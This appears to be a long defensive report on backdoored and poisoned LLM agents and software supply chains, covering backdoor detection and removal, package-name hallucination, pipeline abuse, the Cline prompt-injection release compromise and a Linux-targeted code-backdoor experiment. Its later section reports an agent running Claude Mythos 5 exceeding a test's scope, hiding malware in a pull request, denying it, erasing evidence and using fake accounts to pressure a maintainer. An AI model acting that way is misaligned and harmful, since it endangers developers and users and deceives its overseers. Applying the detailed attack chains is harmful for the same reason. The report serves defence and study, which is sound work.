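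The scanner extracts memorised text, looks for suspicious pieces and ranks them as possible triggers. It doesn't need to know in advance what the backdoor does. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models with fixed outputs and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It was less reliable for backdoors whose output varies, such as those that write different insecure code each time.

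Kerkoporta's payloads are fixed commands, which should suit this scanner. Three people worked on both Kerkoporta and the scanner, but Syros and colleagues report no test of the scanner on their models. A backdoor tied to one harness could be harder to confirm, because even the right trigger would appear to do nothing unless the scanner also supplied the right tool.

The scanner is also weak against triggers based on a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, a paper from September 2026, tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on a backdoor that responds to an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor.

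If the original model is public, as Qwen3.5 is, a buyer can also look at what the fine-tuning changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several ways to do this on Qwen3.5-4B, the smaller of the models used in Kerkoporta. The best method subtracts the original weights from the new ones, finds the main directions of change and translates each direction into a ranked list of words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word describing the backdoor was among the first ten.

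That result is encouraging, but the researchers knew which word to look for, while a real auditor would have to notice something odd in the lists. The backdoors also changed only what the model wrote, for example by steering answers towards a topic, so we don't know whether a harmful tool call would stand out as clearly. Petrowitsch and colleagues found ways to hide a backdoor from comparisons of weights, and other ways to hide one from comparisons of activity or output. No single method resisted both kinds of evasion, so a careful buyer would use more than one.

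Boisvert and colleagues tested an earlier weight-based method on agents. It flags any input that strongly activates what the fine-tuning changed. The method caught every triggered task, but it also flagged 97% of harmless customer service tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks. The researchers attribute the false alarms to the examples they used to define normal behaviour, which differed from the agents' actual work. Better examples might make the method usable, though a buyer often won't know in advance what normal work will look like.

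Boisvert's team also tried screening the training data with four safety models, but none caught more than 8% of the poisoned sessions from the first route. Sending a customer's details to a web address can be legitimate, so a filter that lacks the context has little basis for flagging it. Screening worked better on the poisoned web sessions from the third route, which contained visible injected instructions. One model caught 69.3% of them with no false alarms. That would still have left several hundred poisoned sessions, more than the smallest number that had an effect in the first route.

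For most people, the most dependable choice is probably the original developer's release rather than an unknown person's improved version. Fewer people could have planted a backdoor in it, but choosing it means giving up fine-tuned models that may be better at a particular job.

### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

A company that already depends on a downloaded model may prefer to clean it. The obstacle is that the defender doesn't know the trigger, so they can't train the model to ignore it. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested an indirect method with two steps:

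1. The defender plants a second backdoor, with a trigger they know.
2. The defender trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, in the hope that this also removes the attacker's backdoor.

The reasoning is that two backdoors in one model may rely on some of the same internal mechanisms. Earlier research had found such overlap in language models generally, and Huang's team applied the idea to agents that use tools. They worked with Qwen3-8B in a simulated environment, with payloads such as deleting login keys, changing a bank password and emailing an outsider. The triggers included a location, a range of network addresses and the language of the user's request.

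Across 115 experiments, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Some of the others survived fully or in a weaker form, and in some cases the attacker's trigger now set off the defender's planted action, so that action should be harmless. After the second step, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

In one version of the second step, the model learned to ignore the defender's trigger and carry on with the task. In the other, it learned to say that it had recognised the trigger and then refuse the harmful action. Ignoring the trigger worked better, with 21 of 22 runs below the 5% mark compared with 14 of 18 for refusing, and reduced ordinary performance by about four percentage points.

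An attacker can make cleaning harder by planting several backdoors at once. When a model contained two to four, the first step erased only about 36% of them. The full procedure, which uses an unrelated backdoor, still cleared 19 of 21. In a separate test, the defender had already discovered one of the attacker's triggers. Training the model to ignore that trigger also cleared the attacker's other backdoors in 52 of 60 cases (87%). This could help after an incident, when investigators may know one trigger and suspect others.

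These results are much better than those from ordinary clean training, which left the backdoors in *BadAgent* and *Malice in Agentland* mostly intact. Kerkoporta's reinforcement learning also improved the model without weakening its backdoor. Unlike ordinary clean examples, the two-step method trains the model to abandon a triggered action, and this seems to carry over to triggers not used in training.

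It may have carried over unusually well here because Huang and colleagues built the attacker's and the defender's backdoors with the same method. In both, the model wrote a short phrase announcing the trigger before it acted, so the two were probably more alike than a defender's backdoor and an unknown attacker's would be. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), a paper on the same idea in language models generally, warns that an attacker could design a backdoor to differ internally from those defenders are likely to use.

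The cleaned models also kept traces of the original backdoor. When Huang's team examined one model's internal activity, they found signs that it still detected the attacker's trigger, though it no longer acted on it. It's unclear whether later fine-tuning could restore the harmful action.

Huang's team could measure whether cleaning worked only because they had planted the backdoors and knew the triggers. A real defender would see a model that behaves normally before and after cleaning, with no direct way to tell whether it had a backdoor or whether cleaning had removed it. The defender would still need to limit what the cleaned model's commands could do.

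## Package installation as the point of compromise

Agents routinely install packages, and an installation can run code that neither the agent nor its user has read. A backdoored model could therefore cause harm by writing an ordinary install command with the wrong package name. Models also get package names wrong without being poisoned, and attackers can exploit these errors without access to training data.

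### What runs during an installation

A package is a bundle of code that other programs can reuse, and a registry is a site that distributes packages. JavaScript developers mostly use the npm registry and its installer, also called npm. Python developers mostly use the PyPI registry and the pip installer.

Some packages need preparation before they work, such as compiling part of their code for the user's machine. An npm package can include install scripts for this, which run before, during or after the installation. A Python package can include a file called setup.py, which pip runs when it builds the package from source. (Pip can also install a prebuilt version, called a wheel, without running the package's code.)

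An install script has the same access as the agent that started the installer, usually that of the developer's own account. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) points out that the agent inherits the developer's full environment, including API keys, cloud credentials and git settings. It also cites research showing that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, so a user who approves one package is also approving code from many others.

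*CHASE* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious Python packages, analyzes a real one called ethereim. During installation, its setup.py checked whether the computer ran Windows, decrypted hidden code and ran it. That code downloaded more code from the attacker's site and ran it.

In October 2025, Koi Security found a larger campaign on npm, which it named PhantomRaven. Its 126 packages had over 86,000 downloads. The visible packages contained only a harmless greeting, but each listed a dependency (another package it needs) at a web address outside the registry. In the few seconds that an installation takes, the installer fetched this dependency from the attacker's server and ran its install script, which searched settings files and environment variables for email addresses and access tokens, including keys used by build pipelines.

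### What the installers now block

PhantomRaven relied on two npm features that are now off by default. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announces that npm 12 no longer runs dependencies' install scripts or fetches dependencies from web addresses unless the user allows it. npm 12 also stops compiling native code automatically. According to the security company Socket, attackers had already exploited that step to run code without an install script.

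The alternative installer pnpm blocked install scripts about eighteen months earlier, in January 2025. Robert, who compares pnpm with npm on a technical blog, writes that since April 2026 pnpm has also refused to install releases less than a day old. Npm has offered a similar delay since February 2026, but it is off by default. Pip still runs setup.py when it builds from source, so a developer's protection depends on the language they use.

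Npm's block is also fairly easy to bypass. Npm skips the script, prints a warning and finishes the installation. If the package then fails to work, an agent with a shell may read the warning and run npm's command to allow the script.

Blocking install scripts doesn't help if the malicious code is in the package itself. In August 2026, OpenSourceMalware described an npm package that posed as a mobile payment tool and ran its payload as soon as a program imported it. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* linked another package reported by the same researchers to a campaign of 846 packages. A developer might not import such a package until days after installing it, but an agent will often import it within a minute to check that the installation worked.

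### One name in an editor and in an agent's session

Python programs often read web pages with Beautiful Soup, a library they import as bs4. A model might write bs5 instead.

In an editor, the suggestion is one line of text. When the developer runs the program, Python reports that it has no module called bs5. A search for the module would probably lead to Beautiful Soup's documentation, which gives the right name, but some developers would skip the search and type an install command with the name from the error.

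In an agent's session, the same line leads to this sequence:

1. The agent writes the script and runs it.
2. Python reports the missing module, and the harness adds the error to the context.
3. The agent issues an install command for bs5.
4. If someone has registered that name, the installer downloads their package, and its code may run immediately.
5. The agent runs the script again, which imports the package and runs any code that step 4 didn't.

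If nobody has registered the name, step 4 fails and the agent has to look for the correct package name. If an attacker has registered it, their package can include a working copy of Beautiful Soup, so the script works and the agent reports success.

Bagmar and Saraf tested how carefully agents check what they install by hiding attacks in the documentation and settings of realistic Python projects, then asking agents to set the projects up. They used nine combinations of harness and model, all presumably unpoisoned. They counted a run as caught only if the agent avoided or flagged the problem before installing anything. The table gives the combined results for all nine.

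| What the attacker put in the project | Caught in total | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|
| An obvious misspelling of a package's name | 268 of 270 | 29 of 30 |
| A real name with its hyphen or dot changed | 217 of 270 | 2 of 30 |
| An instruction to use an untrusted registry at a local address | 17 of 90 | 0 of 10 |
| A hidden line that adds an untrusted registry | 25 of 90 | 0 of 10 |
| An old version with a published security flaw | 0 of 270 | 0 of 30 |
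| An error message that recommends a package | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 |

The agents were good at spotting bad package names but poor at spotting bad sources. In 68 of the 91 runs where an agent installed a badly named package, it flagged the name only after the installation, when an install script would already have run. Detection depended on the harness as well as the model. Claude Opus 4.8 caught the untrusted local registry in all ten runs in Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 in GitHub's Copilot CLI.

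The result in the last row may not apply to the bs5 example. No agent installed a package because an error message recommended it, but those agents were suspicious because the package appeared in an error message and nowhere in the project's list of dependencies. In the bs5 example, the agent wrote the import itself, and the error only repeats the name it chose. It has much less reason to be suspicious, though Bagmar and Saraf didn't test this case.

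### How often models invent package names

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) is the standard measurement of how often models invent package names when writing code. The study used 16 models from 2023 and 2024 to generate 576,000 code samples, then checked whether the packages they referenced existed. On average, 5.2% of the package references from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open models were invented. The invented references included 205,474 different names.

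Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026. The share of package names that were invented ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. The rate for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, was 4.80%, so the large gap between open and commercial models has closed, at least among the leading ones.

Commercial models may not have improved. Churilov's final figures exclude correct code in which a library's import name differs from its package name, as with Beautiful Soup. Earlier versions of the paper, which followed Spracklen's method more closely, put the five models between 4.62% and 6.10%, about the same as commercial models in 2024.

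How often a coding model invents package names depends heavily on the request. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer and found that they invented names at rates of 0 to 10% on routine tasks and 40 to 73% on prompts designed to elicit fake packages.

None of these studies covers agents, which can search a registry before installing a package. The nearest figures for agents come from a July 2026 study of a related attack called HalluSquatting. SecurityWeek reports that invented names occurred in up to 85% of requests to copy a popular code repository and up to 100% of requests to install a skill, which is a file of instructions for an agent. These are the highest observed rates for repositories and skills, so we still don't know how often a current agent tries to install a package that doesn't exist.

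### Who registers the invented names

In slopsquatting, an attacker registers a package name that models tend to invent and publishes malware under it. This is cheap because anyone with an email address can publish on npm or PyPI, and neither registry reviews a first upload. Churilov estimates that finding the names would cost an attacker about $1,160 in model fees. All five models in that study invented the same 104 names, so one registration could reach users of several companies' products. Some of these names are unavailable, however, because the registries reserve or prohibit them.

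So far, few attackers seem to be registering the package names that models invent. Of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's study, people registered 25 within about six months. One of the 25 carried malware that npm later removed. Churilov didn't inspect most of the others, and researchers also register invented names to stop attackers from using them. If models suggest the registered names as often as the other invented ones, only about one package reference in 2,000 would be to an invented name that someone had then registered. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

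In the best-known early case, Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, noticed that models kept recommending a Python package called huggingface-cli. A tool of that name exists, but it belongs to a package with a different name. As a test, Lanyado registered a harmless package under the wrong name. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* reports more than 15,000 downloads between December 2023 and March 2024, while Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* reports 30,000 in three months. Nobody has established how many of these came from AI-generated code. A news report in the AI Incident Database found the incorrect install command in instructions published by Alibaba.

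The react-codeshift case, from January 2026, involves agents more directly. Eriksen, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, traces the name to October 2025, when someone added 47 AI-written skills to a public repository. At least two of them told agents to run react-codeshift, which appears to combine the names of two real tools. People copied the repository, and by the time Eriksen registered the name to protect it, 237 repositories contained the instruction.

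The skills used npx, a command that downloads a package and runs its program straight away. No install script has to run, so npm 12's new default wouldn't have stopped an attacker here. Eriksen saw about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal for automatic scanners, and then between one and four a day. According to Eriksen, downloads of an unused package normally drop to zero after the first day, and the later ones came from agents following the skills. That is plausible, but download counts don't show whether an agent ran the command or a person copied it. The package was empty, so nobody was harmed.

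PhantomRaven did cause harm, but its connection to invented names is weaker. One of its packages was called unused-imports, while the real one is eslint-plugin-unused-imports. Koi Security attributes such names to slopsquatting and thinks AI recommendations led some victims to the packages. But ESLint, a code-checking tool, uses the same shortened names for add-ons in its settings files, so a person could easily make the same mistake without AI.

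### Poisoning a model to recommend a chosen package

As far as anyone knows, all the invented names above were errors by unpoisoned models. To exploit such errors, an attacker has to discover which names a model invents and register one before anyone else does. Poisoning would let the attacker choose the name, prepare the package and then train the model to recommend it.

Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way in *Thought-Transfer*, using the name bs5. They started with a public dataset of 20,000 coding problems, each with written-out reasoning and an answer, of the kind that developers download to improve a model's reasoning. They used another language model to blend reasoning from web-scraping tasks that used bs5 into the reasoning of 200 examples, and left the questions and answers unchanged. None of the 200 problems was about collecting data from web pages.

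A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on the dataset imported bs5 in 98% of cases when asked to write web-scraping programs. A developer who checked every answer in the dataset would have found nothing wrong, because the poison was only in the reasoning. In a similar attack that promoted a fictional chemistry textbook, further training on clean data reduced the success rate only from 81% to 80%.

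The researchers counted an import line as a success. No agent ran the code, and there was no package to install, so the experiment tested the poisoned suggestion but not the compromise. Syros and colleagues tested execution by training agents to issue harmful commands and running them. An install command should be easier to teach than those commands because it looks like normal work, but nobody appears to have tested a poisoned agent that installs the attacker's package.

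An attacker can also choose which package name a model suggests without poisoning the model. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) studies skills that steer an agent towards a chosen package, and *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) does the same with files of coding rules. *ImportSnare* (2025) plants the name in documentation that a model looks up while it writes code. This attack worked less well for JavaScript than for Python and Rust. If an agent installs a malicious package, investigators should probably check its skills, rule files and retrieved documentation before the training data.

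### Lockfiles, waiting periods and internal registries

A lockfile records the exact version of each package in a project, usually with a hash of its contents, so that later installations fetch the same files. This protects a project if someone tampers with a package or publishes a malicious update to it, but not when an agent adds a new malicious package, because the installer records that package's hash. If the agent then commits the lockfile, everyone else on the project will install the same malware.

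A minimum package age gives researchers time to find malware before users install it. By default, pnpm applies its one-day limit to packages already in a lockfile as well as to new ones. The limit works well against malware reported within hours, but it would have done little against some of PhantomRaven's packages, which went undetected for weeks. It is weaker still against poisoning. The attacker has to wait months for a company to train and release a model, so a package registered at the start will be old enough by the time an agent installs it.

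Another approach is to check that a package exists. *YUL* (2026) describes a check in the harness that blocks invented packages before the agent can add them to a project's list of dependencies. The check works regardless of what the model does, but an attacker can defeat it by registering the name. It still helps by keeping unregistered names out of public files, where they could spread as react-codeshift did. Raj and Sahu add a second check for suspicious features in a package's name and registry record. Bagmar and Saraf propose checking the name, source and version before any code runs, and report that this closes most of the gaps they found.

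Many companies run an internal registry for their private packages. If developers add it alongside the public one, pip looks in both and takes the higher version number. An attacker who learns the name of a private package can publish a public one with the same name and a higher version number. This attack, called dependency confusion, has worked against Apple and Microsoft. Bagmar and Saraf tested a version in which the extra registry itself offered a malicious copy of a common testing tool. The five combinations that used Claude models caught it every time, while the other four caught it in 5 of 40 runs.

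An agent working outside the company's network may be unable to reach the internal registry. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) creates this situation with projects whose tests can pass only if the agent fakes the missing package or changes the tests. If an attacker had registered a package with the same name on a public registry, the agent could install that instead, which would look more legitimate than either of the other options.

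An internal registry is strongest when it holds only approved packages and is the installer's only source. An unapproved name then fails to install, whether the model invented it or an attacker trained the model to write it. The company still has to review new packages often and judge each one correctly. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) cites figures from the security company Bloom of two to three direct package installations a day on a typical developer's machine. Many of those will be packages the company already uses, but with hundreds of developers the rest could produce a long queue. Reviewers in a hurry may then approve a plausible name without looking inside the package.

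## Build pipelines and pushed commits

A malicious package first harms the machine that installs it. An agent that can change a shared repository can spread the harm to other machines, because build servers run the repository's pipeline files, colleagues' editors read its settings, and everyone who installs the finished program runs its code.

### Files that run commands on other machines

A pipeline file lists the commands that a build server should run after certain events, such as a new commit. GitHub calls each such set of commands a workflow. Some workflows need secret keys, such as the token that a registry requires to publish a new version of a package. The build server supplies that token while the workflow runs, so anyone who can edit the commands can add one that copies it. Even if a developer's laptop holds no publishing keys, an agent on that laptop can still get them by editing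 the pipeline file, which will later run on the build server.

Settings files can also run commands on colleagues' machines. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* (2026) names seven common tools whose settings can include a shell command: the editors VS Code and Cursor, the agents Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and the package managers npm, Composer and Bundler. Some run the command when a developer installs dependencies or starts the tests. Others run it when someone opens the folder or begins an agent session, usually after asking once whether the user trusts the project. SafeDep, which sells protection against such attacks, says developers click through that question without reading it.

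Attackers have already used these files in a campaign called Miasma, which affected 121 repositories. In one repository, a single commit added six files. Five were launchers containing the same short command, which started the sixth, a 4.3-megabyte program that stole cloud, npm and GitHub credentials. The commit message described a routine dependency update and included an instruction to skip the usual build. The program was too large for GitHub's code search to index, so a search could find only the launchers.

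SafeDep doesn't connect Miasma to a poisoned model. But agents often edit settings files, and a backdoored model could write a launcher like these in a few lines. The command would run when a colleague pulled the change and opened the project. That delays the harm by hours or days, but the colleague doesn't need to use the poisoned model or any agent.

### From one edit to a published release

Suppose a developer of an open-source library asks an agent to make the tests run faster, and the agent's model has a backdoor. The agent edits the pipeline file so that the build server reuses earlier downloads, but it also adds a line that sends the server's secret keys to an attacker.

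| Step | What happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | The agent changes the pipeline file on the developer's laptop | The developer, by reading the change before it leaves the laptop |
| Push | The agent commits the change and pushes it to a new branch, a separate line of work in the shared repository | An access token that doesn't permit changes to pipeline files |
| Test run | The build server runs the changed file to test the branch | A rule that a person must approve the run, or keys that test runs can't read |
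| Merge | The change joins the main branch | A colleague's review, if branch protection requires one |
| Release | The pipeline builds the library and publishes it | A person who must approve each release |
| Update | Other people install the new version | A waiting period before installers accept new releases |

Branch protection is a hosting platform setting that blocks direct changes to a chosen branch, usually the main one. It can require passing tests and another person's approval. In this example it acts at the merge, which may be too late. When someone pushes to a branch on GitHub, the build server normally runs that branch's version of the pipeline file, and the run can read the repository's ordinary secrets. The attacker could therefore have those secrets before any reviewer opens the change. If one of them is a publishing key, the attacker can publish a version of the library directly,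 skipping the remaining steps.

The team can prevent this by storing the publishing key in a GitHub environment, a group of secrets that only certain branches or approved runs can use. The test run would then have no publishing key to send, and a reviewer could still catch the poisoned code before it had access to the key. This is harder for a project with one maintainer, because nobody else can review the code.

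Platforms place stricter limits on outsiders. GitHub normally withholds secrets from test runs on a pull request (a proposed change) from someone else's copy of the repository, and it can hold those runs until a maintainer approves them. When GitHub launched its coding agent in May 2025, it applied similar limits. The agent could push only to branches it created, workflows on its pull requests waited for a person's approval, and the developer who assigned the task couldn't give the required review. GitHub changes such defaults over time, and administrators can relax many of them.

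Those limits covered an agent that GitHub hosted. An agent on a laptop usually pushes with the developer's own credentials, so the platform treats its commits as the developer's and applies the same rules to them. A team that wants tighter limits on a local agent has to give it a separate account or a narrower token.

### How an issue title led to an unauthorised Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding agent whose makers had announced five million installations. In December 2025 they added a workflow in which Claude Opus 4.5 read each new issue (a public bug report or question) on Cline's GitHub page and wrote a first response. The resulting attack is the clearest example of how far pipeline privileges can reach. It relied on prompt injection rather than a poisoned model, because Claude followed instructions that an outsider could put in an issue's title.

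Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, describes the chain that this made possible:

1. The attacker opens an issue whose title tells the agent to install a package. Anyone with a GitHub account could do this, and the workflow copied the title straight into the agent's prompt.
2. The agent installs the package, and its install script runs the attacker's code on the build server.
3. That code fills the repository's cache, a store of downloaded files that workflows share to save time. Once a cache exceeds 10 gigabytes, GitHub deletes the entries that have gone unused for longest. The attacker then puts altered files in their place.
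4. At about two in the morning, UTC, Cline's nightly release workflow loads the altered files. That workflow holds the keys for publishing Cline on npm and two editor marketplaces, and the attacker's code copies them.
5. The attacker publishes their own version of Cline.

The triage workflow looked fairly safe on its own. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), its permissions let it read the code but write only to issues. Khan notes that the only secret it could reach directly was the Claude API key. But any workflow running on the main branch could write to the cache, whether or not it needed to, and the release workflow used the cache's contents without checking them. Branch protection did not stop the attack because the attacker never proposed a change to Cline's code.

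Khan tested only the first two steps, in a separate copy of the repository, where Claude installed the package in every attempt. He reported the problem to Cline on 1 January 2026, got no useful reply to several messages, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within half an hour and began replacing its publishing keys. It deleted the wrong npm token, but npm's management page then showed no active tokens, so the team believed it had finished.

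On 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only change was an install script that installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. The version stayed up for about eight hours, and LWN (2026), a Linux news site, reports an estimate of 4,000 downloads. OpenClaw can have full access to a computer and nobody had agreed to install it, so Cline is being generous when it calls the payload benign because OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source project. Still, the same script could have installed a password stealer, and Willison (2026) is right that users were lucky.

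SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen, so it isn't certain that the thief followed Khan's route. However, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the attack to a specific issue whose title contained injected instructions. Khan also found that several nightly releases had failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way that suggests someone had tampered with the cache. This was before he published anything, so at least one other person had probably found the flaw independently. The thief very likely used Khan's route, though the person who altered the cache may not be the one who published version 2.3.0.

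Cline told Khan that its production releases had needed a maintainer's approval. But that approval applied only to the official workflow, so anyone with the token could publish from any computer without it. The nightly token could also publish production versions, because Cline used one npm package for both. The security company StepSecurity found that earlier versions had come from an automated pipeline, with records that cryptographically link a package to its source code and build. Somebody had published 2.3.0 manually from a user account, without those records. If npm had accepted Cline releases only from the pipeline, the stolen token alone would not have been enough to publish one. However, an attacker whose code was still running inside the release workflow could perhaps have published from there, and the records would have looked genuine.

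A poisoned model in the triage job could have started the same chain from an issue title that contained only a trigger and no instructions. A filter that searches issues for suspicious requests would then have had much less to detect. Khan's main recommendations would work in either case. He advises projects to remove the triage agent's shell access, stop release workflows from using shared caches, and give nightly builds keys that can't publish production versions.

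### A backdoor that activates on Linux code

Pushing a commit can also spread the older kind of payload, the latent flaw. In July 2026 the security company AISLE published Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, an experiment on models that alter code in one chosen project and behave normally everywhere else. Mada fine-tuned five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, with between 8 and 117 billion parameters. When asked to fix a bug in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, each model was meant to fix it and slip in one extra line. The line was harmless and only wrote the word "Hacked" to a log.

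Most training runs used 2,500 examples. In 802 of them, the model fixed a bug in a Linux kernel file and added the line. Another 787 fixed the same kinds of bug in other C programs, including other operating systems' kernels, without adding the line. These taught the model to react to Linux rather than to all C code. The rest were fixes in other languages and some taken from real projects. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours on one graphics processor and cost about $30.

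Mada then gave each model 941 requests to repair a vulnerability:

| Test files | Requests | Extra line added |
|---|---|---|
| Linux files whose paths appeared in training | 150 | 100% |
| Linux files kept out of training | 463 | 100% |
| Other C programs and other kernels | 162 | 0% |
| Other languages and real fixes | 166 | 0% |

All five models had the same scores and applied the correct repair every time. The original models never added the line. There were no false triggers in 328 requests outside Linux, so the true false-trigger rate on similar requests is probably below 1%.

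Results this clean deserve some suspicion, though, especially from a company that sells security for downloaded models. The 463 requests in the second row came from only four files. The two examples Mada published are tiny functions with generic names, much simpler than most kernel code, so the models may have recognised the pattern easily. A fixed line is also about the easiest payload to teach, and the real vulnerabilities in Tran and colleagues' experiment appeared less reliably. Mada says an attacker could train a model to insert complex, hard-to-spot flaws, but he didn't test this.

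The models produced structured edits that a harness could apply to a file. Nobody committed the edits or ran the code. An agent with permission to commit could put such an edit into a shared repository without a developer accepting it. Execution privileges would therefore shorten the early part of the slow chain and leave the later part unchanged.

The remaining protection depends on where the commit goes. On a protected branch, a colleague still has to approve it. Mada argues that a reviewer who asks only whether the bug is fixed will approve the commit because the repair is correct. This is plausible, but his experiment included no reviewers. On an unprotected branch with automatic releases, the flaw could reach users before anyone has read the code. Linux itself is hard to compromise this way because maintainers decide which submitted changes to include. A company that keeps its own modified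 copy of Linux for a router or a camera may have far fewer people checking changes.

### What Claude Mythos 5 did to get code merged

Agents can also pressure reviewers. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to push the maintainer into accepting it. Neither AISI nor Anthropic attributes this to poisoning. No attacker had asked for it, and the agent was trying to complete a task AISI had set.

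Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the task as retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The conditions were unusual in that AISI had deliberately left internet access on and had switched off the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general releases to block cyberattacks. Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope in 9 of its 43 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions across seven models and 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the 19 were part of one long effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so they aren't independent events.

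That agent had searched the internet for anything connected to the exercise and found two developers who had nothing to do with it. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reconstructs its plan from AISI's technical report. The agent would hide malware in one developer's software, wait for an automatic update to bring the altered program onto a machine in the simulated network, and take control of it. The developer's software had no such connection to the simulated network, so the plan could not have worked.

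The attempt lasted 34 hours. The agent's pull request contained a working bug fix and a hidden program that would download malware. The program checked where it was running and stayed inactive on build servers, so the project's automated tests would probably not have revealed it. If the maintainer had merged the change, it would have compromised the project's developers and then, through the release workflow, people who downloaded the project's installers.

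When a bystander publicly warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and rewrote its branch history to remove the evidence. It tried three versions of the payload as people objected to each. It also used a second account to pose as a user of the software and say it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, but the maintainer still refused the change.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) confirms that nobody came to harm in the real world. People prevented harm by reading the code and opening it in an isolated environment. The agent had no special access to the project and had to request a merge like any outside contributor. Many agents work in their users' repositories, where they may be able to push to the main branch without anyone's approval. In its first report, AISI said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was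 narrow and depended on human vigilance.

One explanation is that the model believed the whole thing was a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, tested this by replaying simulated versions of the situation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so a mistaken belief about the test can't explain all of the behaviour. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

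In some of the original runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. This may have pushed it towards more extreme methods. But AISI reports that agents acted this way even in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

No published poisoning experiment has produced anything like this campaign. The backdoors that Hu, Syros and Mada planted trigger a fixed command or a fixed line, and they include no response to a reviewer's objections. Mythos 5 adapted to each objection without any training by an attacker. An attacker who backdoored a model that capable might need to plant only the goal of getting a piece of code merged, and the model could work out how to persuade reviewers. Whether an attacker could plant a goal as reliably as a command is an open question, and it matters most for projects where human review is the last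 check before release.

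## Who or what stops a harmful command

An agent's command needs only permission to run, which can come from a user who reads a prompt, a second model that screens commands, or a setting that lets nearly everything through. Other controls limit the files, network addresses and accounts a command can reach once it runs, without judging the command itself.

### What people do with permission prompts

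A permission prompt shows the user what the agent is about to do and waits for an answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code used to show one by default for every file write and shell command. A careful user could stop any payload they recognised as harmful.

Users accept 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, so they seem to read plans more closely than commands. Reading the plan won't help much against a backdoor if the trigger is in a file the agent opens only while carrying out the plan.

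Many users have also stopped seeing the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that runs nearly everything without asking, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to approve certain shell commands automatically. Many of these rules approve all use of a programming language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything.

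To find out whether people would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it never ran anything dangerous. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Claude Code's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

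The check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that the check allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

Testers also blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's blocking rate stayed flat. In a long session, a trigger could easily appear after the user has stopped paying attention.

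These figures should be treated as rough. Anthropic studied its own product and published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, and developers might look harder at a command that could delete a week of their own work. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care, and a real payload might look much less dangerous than the test commands did. Even if the true block rate were three times as high, prompts would still fail to stop more than half of dangerous commands.

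The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, and the developers in Oh and colleagues' experiment accepted poisoned code in 82.5% of cases when a tool wrote whole passages for them. The tasks differ too much to compare exactly, but a permission prompt looks about as weak as the acceptance step it replaced.

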